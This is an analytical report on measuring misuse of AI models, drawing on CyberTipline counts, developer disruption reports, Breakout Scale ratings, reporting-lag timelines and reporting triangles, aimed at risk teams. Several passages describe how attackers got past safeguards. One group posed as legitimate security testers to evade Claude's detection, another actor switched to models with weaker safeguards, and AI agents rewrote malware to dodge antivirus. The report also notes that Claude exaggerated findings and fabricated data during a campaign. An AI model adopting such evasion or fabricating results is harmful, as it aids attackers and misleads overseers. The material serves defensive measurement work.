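OpenAI's count rose 79-fold in the first of those years. The company gave three causes: it had expanded its capacity to review reports, more of its products accepted image uploads, and it had more users. ChatGPT was already one of the most widely used apps in the world in early 2024, so user growth can explain only a small part of the rise. When a product starts to accept images, hash-matching begins to produce reports of users uploading known images, which they couldn't do there before. These uploads are a real change in what people do with the product, but they don't mean that a larger share of users have harmful aims. Extra review capacity raises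 only the detection rate. OpenAI did not say how much each cause contributed.

The next rise was much smaller, at 69%. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* also gives 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026, nearly the same as the number of reports, and the two figures were just as close a year earlier. OpenAI may report the same user or piece of content several times, and its report total includes supplemental reports that add information to earlier ones, so the similar figures don't mean that each report covers one new image.

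It is also unclear how often OpenAI's models produced abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company reports both uploads and requests. The total therefore includes reports about people who uploaded existing material and about people who asked for new material and may have been refused. The New York Times listed OpenAI's 75,000 reports under AI-generated images as well, but nothing OpenAI published with the figure supports that classification.

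Anthropic's figures rose about 25-fold in a year, from 613 to 15,079, but they don't all count the same thing. The two 2025 figures count items of content, while the 2026 figure counts reports, each of which can contain several items. Anthropic had also added classifiers to its hash-matching by 2026. Counting only the 12,614 reports that came from hash-matching gives a fairer comparison with the second half of 2025 and reduces the latest rise from threefold to about 2.5-fold. The change of unit still affects that comparison.

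Business growth could account for the whole increase in hash-matched reports. Anthropic's revenue grew between 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold over the same period, by the rough estimate given earlier, so these reports may even have fallen relative to use. The figures are therefore not good evidence that a larger share of Claude's users were uploading illegal images in 2026.

The published parts of Anthropic's total add up to 14,825, which is 254 less than the total. These parts are the reports from hash-matching, the reports from the classifier, and 193 others for matters such as grooming or imminent danger to a child. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion here, but an auditor should ask about it, because a category missing from the breakdown can grow.

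### Questions to ask about a reported figure

The best first check is who filed the reports, because this is often public and quick to find. One company filed 78% of the 485,000 reports, so its practices affected the total more than anything happening across the industry. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but NCMEC received reports from just over 300 of them in 2025. An NCMEC official told the New York Times that the companies filing the most reports are typically the more proactive ones. A developer with no reports may have very little misuse, or may not be looking for it.

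A reported number also depends on what the field meant to the people who filled it in. In June 2026, more than three years after NCMEC began counting reports with a "generative AI nexus", a US senator was still asking it to define the term (Ossoff, 2026). He also asked which companies had filed such reports and how many involved a chatbot conversation. The date a field was added matters too. NCMEC first gave companies the option to label files as AI-generated in October 2023, so some of the rise from 4,700 reports to 67,000 may reflect companies starting to use the label.

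It also helps to know which detector ran, at what threshold, and whether either changed during the period. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced a new tool for detecting abuse material. If the company uses it on its own products, its figures for the second half of 2026 may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Whether the count measures misuse depends on what the detector scanned. Matches in training data come from the web and involve no user. Matches in prompts and uploads show what users tried to do, but only the model's outputs show whether it helped them. Anthropic describes its detection as covering what users upload to its first-party services, so its count provides little information about people who use Claude through another company's platform.

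A reported number may include duplicates. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and only 28% of the videos were. Resubmissions can also inflate a count. X.AI resent all its past reports with fuller information about users after NCMEC found more than 90% of them unusable, and it is unclear whether its count of 135,000 includes both versions. Merging reports can lower a count. In 2024 NCMEC introduced "bundling", which combines reports connected to a single viral event, so part of that year's fall in total reports came from a change in what counts as one report.

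Finally, a reported number depends on whether a person checked the reports before the company sent them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, in 2025 Amazon had people check its reports only after sending them, but it now has people confirm matches from the public web first. If other companies file as many reports in 2026 as they did in 2025, NCMEC's AI-related total will drop from 1.5 million to roughly 400,000. Someone who compares only the two annual totals could mistake this 73% drop for a fall in misuse and credit better safeguards.

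## Reading published disruption reports

Disruption reports give much of the detail that these totals leave out, such as who was behind a set of accounts and what the model did for them, but only for the few cases the publisher chooses. The three best-known series come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Starting from the prompt or from the actor

Investigators sometimes start from suspicious use of a model and try to work out who is responsible, and sometimes start from a group they already know to be hostile and look for its accounts.

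OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case that began with social media posts written by ChatGPT. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators followed them to the institute's website, which ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's models had not generated the articles or the country reports, so the prompts alone would have revealed only a small part of the operation.

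Anthropic trains its systems to detect the planning and writing that go into an influence operation, so it can sometimes find one before it has an audience. A social media company usually finds out only once the posts are circulating. But Anthropic can't see what happens after the content leaves Claude, and relies on public reporting and other companies' data for that. It also acts on tips, and found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

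Google starts with more information about the actors. Its threat intelligence group already tracked many state-backed hackers before chatbots existed, and it can draw on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google examined how groups it was already tracking used its Gemini chatbot. Its recurring *AI Threat Tracker* also covers malware that sends requests to a model while it runs. The November 2025 edition describes one example that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine. The malware got its commands from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so Google could not have found this activity in Gemini's logs.

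Where an investigation starts affects who appears in the report. Google's cases include many state-backed groups partly because Google began with a list of them. A search that begins with prompts is more likely to find a fraudster whom nobody is tracking.

Careless operators are also easier to catch. The Russian operators in one of OpenAI's October 2026 cases mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned earlier that year had also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports describing their methods for avoiding detection on Facebook. An operator who asks only for a few paragraphs of political commentary gives investigators much less evidence.

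### Why the number of cases is a poor measure of trends

From February 2024, when it began public threat reporting, to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. This count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it excludes networks that OpenAI disrupted but did not report. If OpenAI reported only one in fifty of the networks it disrupted, the total would be about 2,000.

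Counting the cases in each report doesn't help much. OpenAI's June 2025 collection described ten, the number TechRadar used in its headline, *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, described eight. OpenAI then published several reports on single subjects, covering two Chinese campaigns in June 2026, the Burke Institute in August and two operations in October. A chart of cases per report would show a fall from ten to two, mainly because the format changed.

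The mix of cases can also mislead. Two of the ten case studies in June 2025 were about cyber operations, whereas the February 2026 collection consisted of scams, influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". Hackers were still using AI during this time, as Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a series of hacking groups that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

Anthropic prefers to publish novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", so the number of published cases could even fall as a technique spreads. For example, it would publish a case study of the first gang to automate a break-in, but probably not of the hundredth gang to do the same.

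OpenAI's reasons for publishing single-subject reports vary. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) acknowledges that two Chinese campaigns gained little authentic engagement. OpenAI published them for what they revealed about the operators' intentions. One campaign blamed AI data centres for high electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT user data. OpenAI has a commercial interest in both subjects, which may have influenced its choice, although that doesn't make the evidence wrong. The Burke Institute case also had a small audience, and OpenAI published it mainly because of the infrastructure behind it.

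Adding up cases also risks counting the same actor twice. One of the ten cases in June 2025 concerned a repeat offender, STORM-2035. OpenAI also publishes some cases both in a collection and on separate pages, such as the campaign it calls "Tech and Tariffs". Duplicates between companies are harder to spot. OpenAI realised only from an Anthropic report that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The 2026 reports may contain another overlap. Anthropic linked its Central African case to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology in its October case but did not firmly attribute that operation to anyone.

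### Developers that publish less

Other developers publish much less about misuse of their models. Microsoft has a large threat intelligence operation and worked with OpenAI on the first disclosures about state-backed hackers in February 2024, but most of its reports concern attacks on its customers. Meta's long-running reports describe networks it removed from Facebook and Instagram, and contain little about who misuses its Llama models. xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, do not appear to publish a comparable series of reports.

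This doesn't mean that people misuse their models less. xAI's many reports to NCMEC suggest that it finds at least one kind of misuse. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts whose users sought help with phishing and malware and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. In June 2026, OpenAI noted that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models running on local machines. The developer of a downloadable model has no logs of what people do with their own copies, so even a diligent company could report little.

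Ranking developers by the number of cases they publish would therefore put the most open and best-staffed companies at the top. If a regulator counted those cases against developers, the easiest way for a developer to improve its standing would be to stop publishing them.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic usually rate the severity of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The rating depends on how far an operation's content spreads, because outsiders can observe that without knowing the operators' goals. The definitions below follow Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, and the examples are OpenAI's.

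| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", China, June 2026 |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "High Five", June 2025 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 (low end) |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | "Bogus Bylines", Iran, October 2026 |
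| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", Russia, October 2026 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None by October 2026 |

The two highest ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Few of OpenAI's earlier cases were rated above One or Two, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

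The Russian operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR, a Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The politician's response raised the operation to Category Five, and an actual ban would have met the definition of Category Six.

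This was a serious operation, but ChatGPT's part in it seems to have been modest. The operators used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, but NPR reports that generating fakes was a minority of their work. Much of what their sham research centre published was original research by Latin American employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. A risk team that wants to know how much harm a model enables should therefore record the model's contribution separately from the rating.

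A Category Four rating can also make an operation sound more impressive than the evidence supports. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. However, many of the articles drew few comments or shares. At least one needed no editor's approval, because a fake author posted it in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and publish.

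The ratings appear to be rising. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* covered OpenAI's May 2024 report, in which no operation scored above Two. OpenAI would have had little reason to leave out an earlier Category Five, so the October 2026 cases are good evidence that a more successful kind of operation now exists among ChatGPT's users. They are weaker evidence that operations in general have become more effective. OpenAI used the Russian operators' reports to their superiors to identify which events to look for, and could then search for news coverage and official denials. Without those reports, it might have rated the same operation much lower. It also had to check the operators' claims, because they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

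Ratings can also look doubtful in hindsight. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". OpenAI (2025) revisited the operation and found that its main X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

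The scale also misses operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that also covers community integration and individual conversations between people and AI. One operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved cloning a real activist's account to talk to his contacts inside Iran. This could endanger those contacts without reaching anyone else. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with an operation called "VAGue Focus". OpenAI rated the operation's public posts at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to rate its covert approaches to individuals.

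### Disputes over the evidence

The most heated dispute about a disruption report followed *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Such indicators are traces of an attack, such as server addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other defenders search their own systems for the same attackers. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of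 these models than everyone else. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data during the campaign.

The first objection was fair, and Anthropic's September 2026 report largely answers it. Anthropic lists indicators for most of the hacking groups it describes. One of them, a suspected Russian espionage group, had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests, and Microsoft separately published a report on that method in July 2026.

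Tentler's doubt has held up less well. The September report describes criminals and a lone hacktivist running attacks with AI agents for hours or days with little supervision. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But these are Anthropic's own findings, so they can't independently confirm the 80% to 90% figure. Indicators of compromise wouldn't confirm it either, because they can show that an attack took place, but only the developer has the logs that show how much of it the model carried out.

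Google's November 2025 tracker presented malware that changes its behaviour while running as the start of a new phase of AI abuse. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica pointed out that ordinary defences could easily detect all five samples in the report. Google had described some of them as experimental, and academics had written one. But Ukraine's computer emergency team had already found another, which used Qwen, in a real attack. The report was therefore sound evidence that hackers had begun to build models into malware, but it gave little reason to think this made the malware more dangerous.

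Outside confirmation has been easier to get for influence operations because so much of the material is public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that, after the Burke Institute case, researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliates. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian journalists on the website Middle East Monitor, which later took down their author pages. Such confirmation rarely shows who was in charge. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the Burke Institute.

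### What the reports can support

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse occurs. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to break into European political organisations. The hacktivist then built a site for looking up people affiliated with a political movement, using tens of millions of rows of personal data. Risk teams could reasonably have debated whether one person could do this with a model's help, but after this case they could debate only how often it happens.

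Selection also distorts estimates of the worst case less than estimates of the average. Developers choose notable cases to publish, so the average severity in a report is probably far higher than the average for all misuse. But the worst case that occurred must be at least as severe as the worst published case. For example, a team can safely say that at least one operation involving ChatGPT reached Category Five. The worst published case is most informative for harms that a developer would probably disclose.

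Changes in method are a little harder to establish. In November 2025, Anthropic described highly automated hacking by one suspected state-backed group. By September 2026, it had found similar methods among criminals, spies and a hacktivist, some of whom used attack software that anyone can download. This is convincing evidence that the method has spread to new kinds of actor, but not of how common it has become within any of them. A method may also have been in use before it was first reported.

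The reports are especially useful for learning how actors combine models, which a single company's ban total cannot show. In its February 2026 collection, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help, so it would be wrong for an indicator to count this refusal as harm prevented.

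### Coding a report

A risk team can learn more from these reports by entering each case in a table with fixed fields. The table below covers seven cases from the cyber and influence sections of Anthropic's September 2026 report. Its confidence field rates how likely it is that the operation took place broadly as described. Confidence is high if an outside organisation has confirmed an important part of the case, medium if Anthropic only published technical traces that others can check, and low if there is neither.

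| Case | Actor type | Harm area | What the model contributed | Outcome | Outside confirmation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state group | Cyber | Ran phishing systems, rebuilt malware that defenders had detected, and carried out parts of break-ins | Stole email records from at least eight organisations | Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method | High |
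| GTG-50014 | Criminals, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Cyber | Did nearly all the work in one mass theft of access tokens | Stole over a terabyte from one company | None cited | Medium |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Cyber | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Stole student data and citizen records | None cited | Low |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Cyber | Scouted and attacked many targets in parallel | Stole an AI vendor's access keys, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model | None cited | Medium |
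| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminals | Cyber | None described | Stole and resold customers' Claude logins | None cited | Medium |
| GTG-50029 | Lone hacktivist | Cyber | Helped develop a new exploit and build the search site | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | None cited | Medium |
| GTG-04001 | Suspected Russian state operation | Influence | Wrote radio scripts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Daily broadcasts, Category Four | All Eyes on Wagner confirmed who was involved | High |

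The fifth row shows why the model's contribution needs its own column. GTG-50021 sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. Anthropic had good reason to publish this crime against Claude's customers, but the case belongs in a misuse indicator only if someone then used the stolen accounts to misuse Claude.

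Anthropic is also the only source for the entries in that column, even where confidence is high. Microsoft could observe the hotel attacks, but not the prompts behind them. A team inside a developer can check the logs for its own cases and should record that it has done so, while an outside team should mark the whole column as the developer's account.

Adding a field for other names and suspected links would help the team match cases that two companies have labelled differently but that involve the same actor. The entries for GTG-04001 and OpenAI's "Dark Clark" would both carry a note about Politology. If investigators later show that one organisation ran both, the team can merge the entries into one for a single actor that used two companies' models.

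## Measuring how late the signal arrives

A table of cases also needs dates, because a developer may publish a case long after the misuse began. In September 2026, Anthropic described a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Most of the social media accounts promoting those sites dated from June and July 2025, so a chart of cases by publication date would place the operation more than a year too late.

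### The four parts of the lag

The reporting lag is the time between the start of misuse and its appearance in a given record. For a published case, it consists of the time from the start of misuse to detection, from detection to the ban, from the ban to an internal report that reaches the developer's risk team, and from that report to publication.

Measuring the four parts of the delay separately is useful because they have different causes. Better detectors shorten the time to detection, and more investigators shorten the time to a ban. The time to an internal report depends mostly on procedure, while the time to publication depends on what the company wants to disclose and when. A risk team inside the developer can work from internal reports and ignore the publication delay, but outsiders have to wait for all four.

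The total alone can also be misleading. Suppose two cases each become public 120 days after the misuse began. In the first, the developer took 100 days to notice the misuse. In the second, it banned the actor within a week and spent the rest of the time writing and checking its report. The actor had far more time to do harm in the first case.

A team should record dates and calculate the intervals from them, since the steps don't always happen in the same order. Investigators may write an internal report before they ban anyone, or ban accounts over several days. The team should record the dates of the first and last bans, and when the developer told victims or the authorities.

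The start date is the hardest to establish. The date the actor opened an account can be months too early. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a team of Russian freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began work on an autonomous drone swarm only in mid-May 2026. The best available date is usually that of the first logged request that reviewers judge to be misuse. However, if the developer deletes unflagged text after 30 days, an investigator who opens a case on day 100 of the misuse may find only the last 30 days of requests, and would then measure a lag of about 30 days instead of 100.

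Detection dates can be ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it detected signs of coordination among the fake news sites on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. That could be the day Anthropic noticed the articles or the day they appeared. If Anthropic noticed them that day, at least 81 days passed before the disruption, because the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by recording when the activity occurred, when it was first flagged and when a reviewer confirmed the misuse.

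### Three timelines

The table below gives the dates for three cases. GTG-1002 is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and GTG-20006 is the suspected Russian state group in Anthropic's September 2026 report. MiniMax is one of the Chinese companies that distilled Claude.

| Step | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse began | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
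| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Withheld | Exact date withheld, but while the campaign was still running |
| Bans | Over the ten days after detection, exact dates withheld | Withheld, but disruption fell between December 2025 and August 2026 | Withheld |
| Internal report | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Publication | 13 November 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 23 February 2026 |

GTG-1002 has the most complete timeline. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that in the ten days after detection, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. If detection was on 15 September, the report was published 59 days later, and about 49 of those days came after the ten-day response, so most of the measurable delay affected only the public.

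It is unclear how long the group used Claude before Anthropic noticed. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, Anthropic took about two weeks at most to detect it, but MITRE may have taken the month from Anthropic's account. The group evaded detection for a while by telling Claude that its members worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained, so a smaller operation using the same story might have lasted longer.

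Ten days is also a long time at the speed of these attacks. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. There was evidence that the group then handed its access to other teams, who may have been able to continue without Claude. The harm may therefore continue after the last ban, which marks only the end of the known misuse of the model.

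Anthropic published the GTG-20006 case between 10 and 283 days after disrupting the group. The public dates don't narrow this range, because they place the disruption anywhere from 1 December 2025 to 31 August 2026. Microsoft described the group's hotel Wi-Fi method in July, so at least that part of the operation was public about six to ten weeks before Anthropic's report. The security company ReversingLabs says it had also identified the malware weeks before the report came out, but this doesn't show that it found the group first, because it is comparing its own detection date with Anthropic's publication date.

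The length of the operation matters here because the group had automated its response to being caught. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic's written account gives no duration for this rewriting, and dating it would also require a start or end date. For example, 130 days of rewriting would have begun around 23 April 2026 if it ended on 31 August 2026, but in July 2025 if it ended on 1 December 2025.

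Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still ran to more than 13 million exchanges in total. Anthropic says it could observe the process from data generation to the model's launch, which suggests that it watched for some time before cutting MiniMax off. If so, part of the delay was deliberate. Watching can help investigators find more accounts and learn what the actor wants, but the actor keeps its access in the meantime.

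How much harm a delay does depends on how fast the actor is working. A later distillation campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so ten days at that rate would have yielded almost 30 million. A risk team should therefore record both the number of days before the ban and what the actor obtained in that time. For distillation this could be the number of successful exchanges, and for hacking the number of organisations breached.

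A ban doesn't always end the misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. It banned the linked accounts and informed authorities that month, but the operator regained access within days. The renewed access needs its own start date, or the case will look as if it ended in May. The public learned about the case on 10 September, at least 102 days after the original bans.

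Much of the delay in publishing cases comes from the reporting schedule. Anthropic's previous threat report came out in November 2025, so a case from December could go unpublished for nine months until the next one, while a case from August was published within a few weeks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It was published on 3 June, between two and 15 months after the bans. Such studies help explain how people misuse models, but they come too late to serve as a warning.

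### The lag between model generations

Published cases can also lag behind the newest models. In the nine months that Anthropic's September 2026 report covers, all but one of the misuse cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models; the exception was a distillation case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. This is weak evidence that the newer models are safe from misuse, because at least three other things could explain the pattern.

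Stronger safeguards pushed some people towards other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them were on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. The safeguards reduced the help these users got, but the users still wanted it, so cases on the newer models could increase quickly if someone found a way around the safeguards.

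Another explanation is that Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public, so many fewer people could misuse them. A clean record among selected users is weak evidence of what would happen after a general release.

The models may also have been available for too short a time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 during 2026, so it was available for only part of the period. Suppose ten harmful operations begin every month on each of two models, and the developer disrupts each operation four months after it begins. Over nine months, the developer would disrupt 90 operations on a model that had been available for years. On a model released three months before the end of the period, it would have disrupted none of the 30 operations that had begun.

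Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation, at least for distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A hacking group that has built its tools around an older model might take longer to switch.

A developer can test these explanations with its own data. If safeguards are the reason, it should see many blocked attempts on the new model but few successes. If short exposure is the reason, cases should accumulate as the model gets older, so comparing models at the same age, such as six months after release, is fairer. This comparison requires recording each model's exact version and release date. "Opus" alone could mean Opus 4.6, which Zhipu used, or Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) in about an hour.

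### Correcting recent figures with a reporting triangle

In any chart of misuse by start date, the most recent period will look too low because many of the cases that began then will only be detected later. At the end of September, a developer may know about an operation that began in January even if it took eight months to detect, but it can know about one that began on 1 September only if it detected it within the month. The line therefore turns down at the end even when misuse is steady or rising.

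The correction uses earlier quarters to estimate how many cases are still to come. Suppose a developer knew of 40 cases from an earlier quarter when that quarter closed, and eventually found 80. It had therefore found half of the eventual total by the close. If it knows of 50 cases at the close of the latest quarter, the same pattern gives 100:

projected total = cases known at close ÷ share usually known at close = 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100

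A chart of the known cases would show a fall from 80 to 50, while the projection gives a rise from 80 to 100.

A reporting triangle applies this correction to several quarters at once. Insurers use this kind of table to estimate the cost of accidents that nobody has reported yet. Each row covers the quarter in which the misuse began, and each column gives the number of cases the developer knew about at a later date. The figures below are invented. They are as of 30 September 2026 and assume that the developer finds all of a quarter's cases by the end of the second quarter after it.

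| Quarter in which misuse began | Known at close | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| January–March 2026 | 42 | 63 | 84 | 84 |
| April–June 2026 | 46 | 69 | Not yet available | 92 |
| July–September 2026 | 50 | Not yet available | Not yet available | 100 |

To fill the gaps, the team first works out how much the counts usually grow. In the three rows with figures for both dates, the total number of cases rose 1.5-fold, from 128 at the end of the quarter to 192 one quarter later. In the two rows that also have figures for the following quarter, the total rose another 1.33-fold, from 123 to 164. The latest quarter's 50 cases should therefore grow to 75 by the end of December and 100 by the end of March. The April–June count already includes the first increase, so it should grow only by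 the second, from 69 to 92.

Without the correction, the latest available counts are 80, 84, 69 and 50, which looks like a 40% fall over the last two quarters. The projected totals, however, rise every quarter.

The projection is uncertain, especially when few cases are known. If each case independently has an even chance of coming to light before the quarter closes, 50 known cases imply a total of roughly 80 to 120, while five imply a total of five to about 16. A triangle is therefore more useful for a developer's full internal record than for the few cases the developer publishes.

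Outsiders can rarely build a reporting triangle, because developers withhold the dates when each case began and when they found it. A regulator could ask for just the quarters, which would be enough to build the triangle and would reveal much less than exact dates.

### When detection becomes faster

The projection depends on a stable lag. If the developer starts to find cases sooner, a larger share will be known at the close, and dividing by the old share will give too high a total. The same 50 cases can then mean very different things:

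| Share of cases actually known at close | Eventual total | Change from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (slower detection) | 125 | Up 56% |
| 50% (no change) | 100 | Up 25% |
| 62.5% (faster detection) | 80 | None |
| 80% (much faster detection) | 63 | Down 21% |

A modest improvement from 50% to 62.5% is enough to remove the whole apparent rise. A team that has just installed a faster detector should therefore report a range, such as 80 to 100, instead of one projection. It can narrow the range when the next quarter's data arrive. If the count has grown from 50 to only 60 by the end of December, instead of the expected 75, detection has probably become faster and the projection of 100 was too high. But a backlog of unreviewed flags could also keep the count low, so the team should check the queue first.

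Comparing the average lag of recent and older cases doesn't show whether detection has become faster, because a recent case can be in the record only if the developer found it quickly. The Russian drone project began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the project was disrupted within about three and a half months of starting. A similar project that took six months to find would be missing from the report. A fair comparison would use the share of cases found within a fixed time, such as 90 days, and include only quarters old enough for the slower cases to have appeared.

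One-off searches can also distort the triangle. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If investigators classed even ten as misuse, those cases would all enter the record at once, though some might otherwise have taken months to find. The developer should label cases from such searches and leave them out when it calculates the usual growth between columns.

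The lag can also differ between serious and minor cases. Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify. If investigators document the most serious cases first, the share in the second half could be too high because many minor cases from that period had not yet been documented. With enough cases, a separate triangle for each level of severity would correct for this.

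## Estimating the misuse that goes undetected

A reporting triangle corrects only for cases that the developer will eventually find, so its projected total leaves out operations that never come to light. To estimate this part of the dark figure, a developer can read a random sample of conversations, correct a classifier's output for its errors, plant test accounts, or compare two lists of actors that separate teams found. All of these methods need the developer's own data, so outsiders can only ask for the results and check how the developer reached them.

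### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read conversations picked by chance, including ones that no detector has flagged. If they read 10,000 and find five cases of misuse, the estimated prevalence is 5 in 10,000, though the true figure could plausibly be between about 2 and 12.

Finding nothing is harder to interpret. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that 10,000 random conversations contain no misuse is (1 − p)^10,000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

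(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

When a large random sample contains no cases of misuse, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an upper limit on the misuse rate, at about 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no misuse, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 30,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

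Reading a random sample of conversations may be good enough for estimating spam, but it is impractical for rare and grave misuse. Suppose one conversation in 10 million involves serious work on a biological weapon. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one like this. At two minutes each, reading them would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people.

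A language model can do most of that reading. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, people will have about 30,000 to check, which takes 1,000 hours. But the audit will miss any misuse the model doesn't flag.

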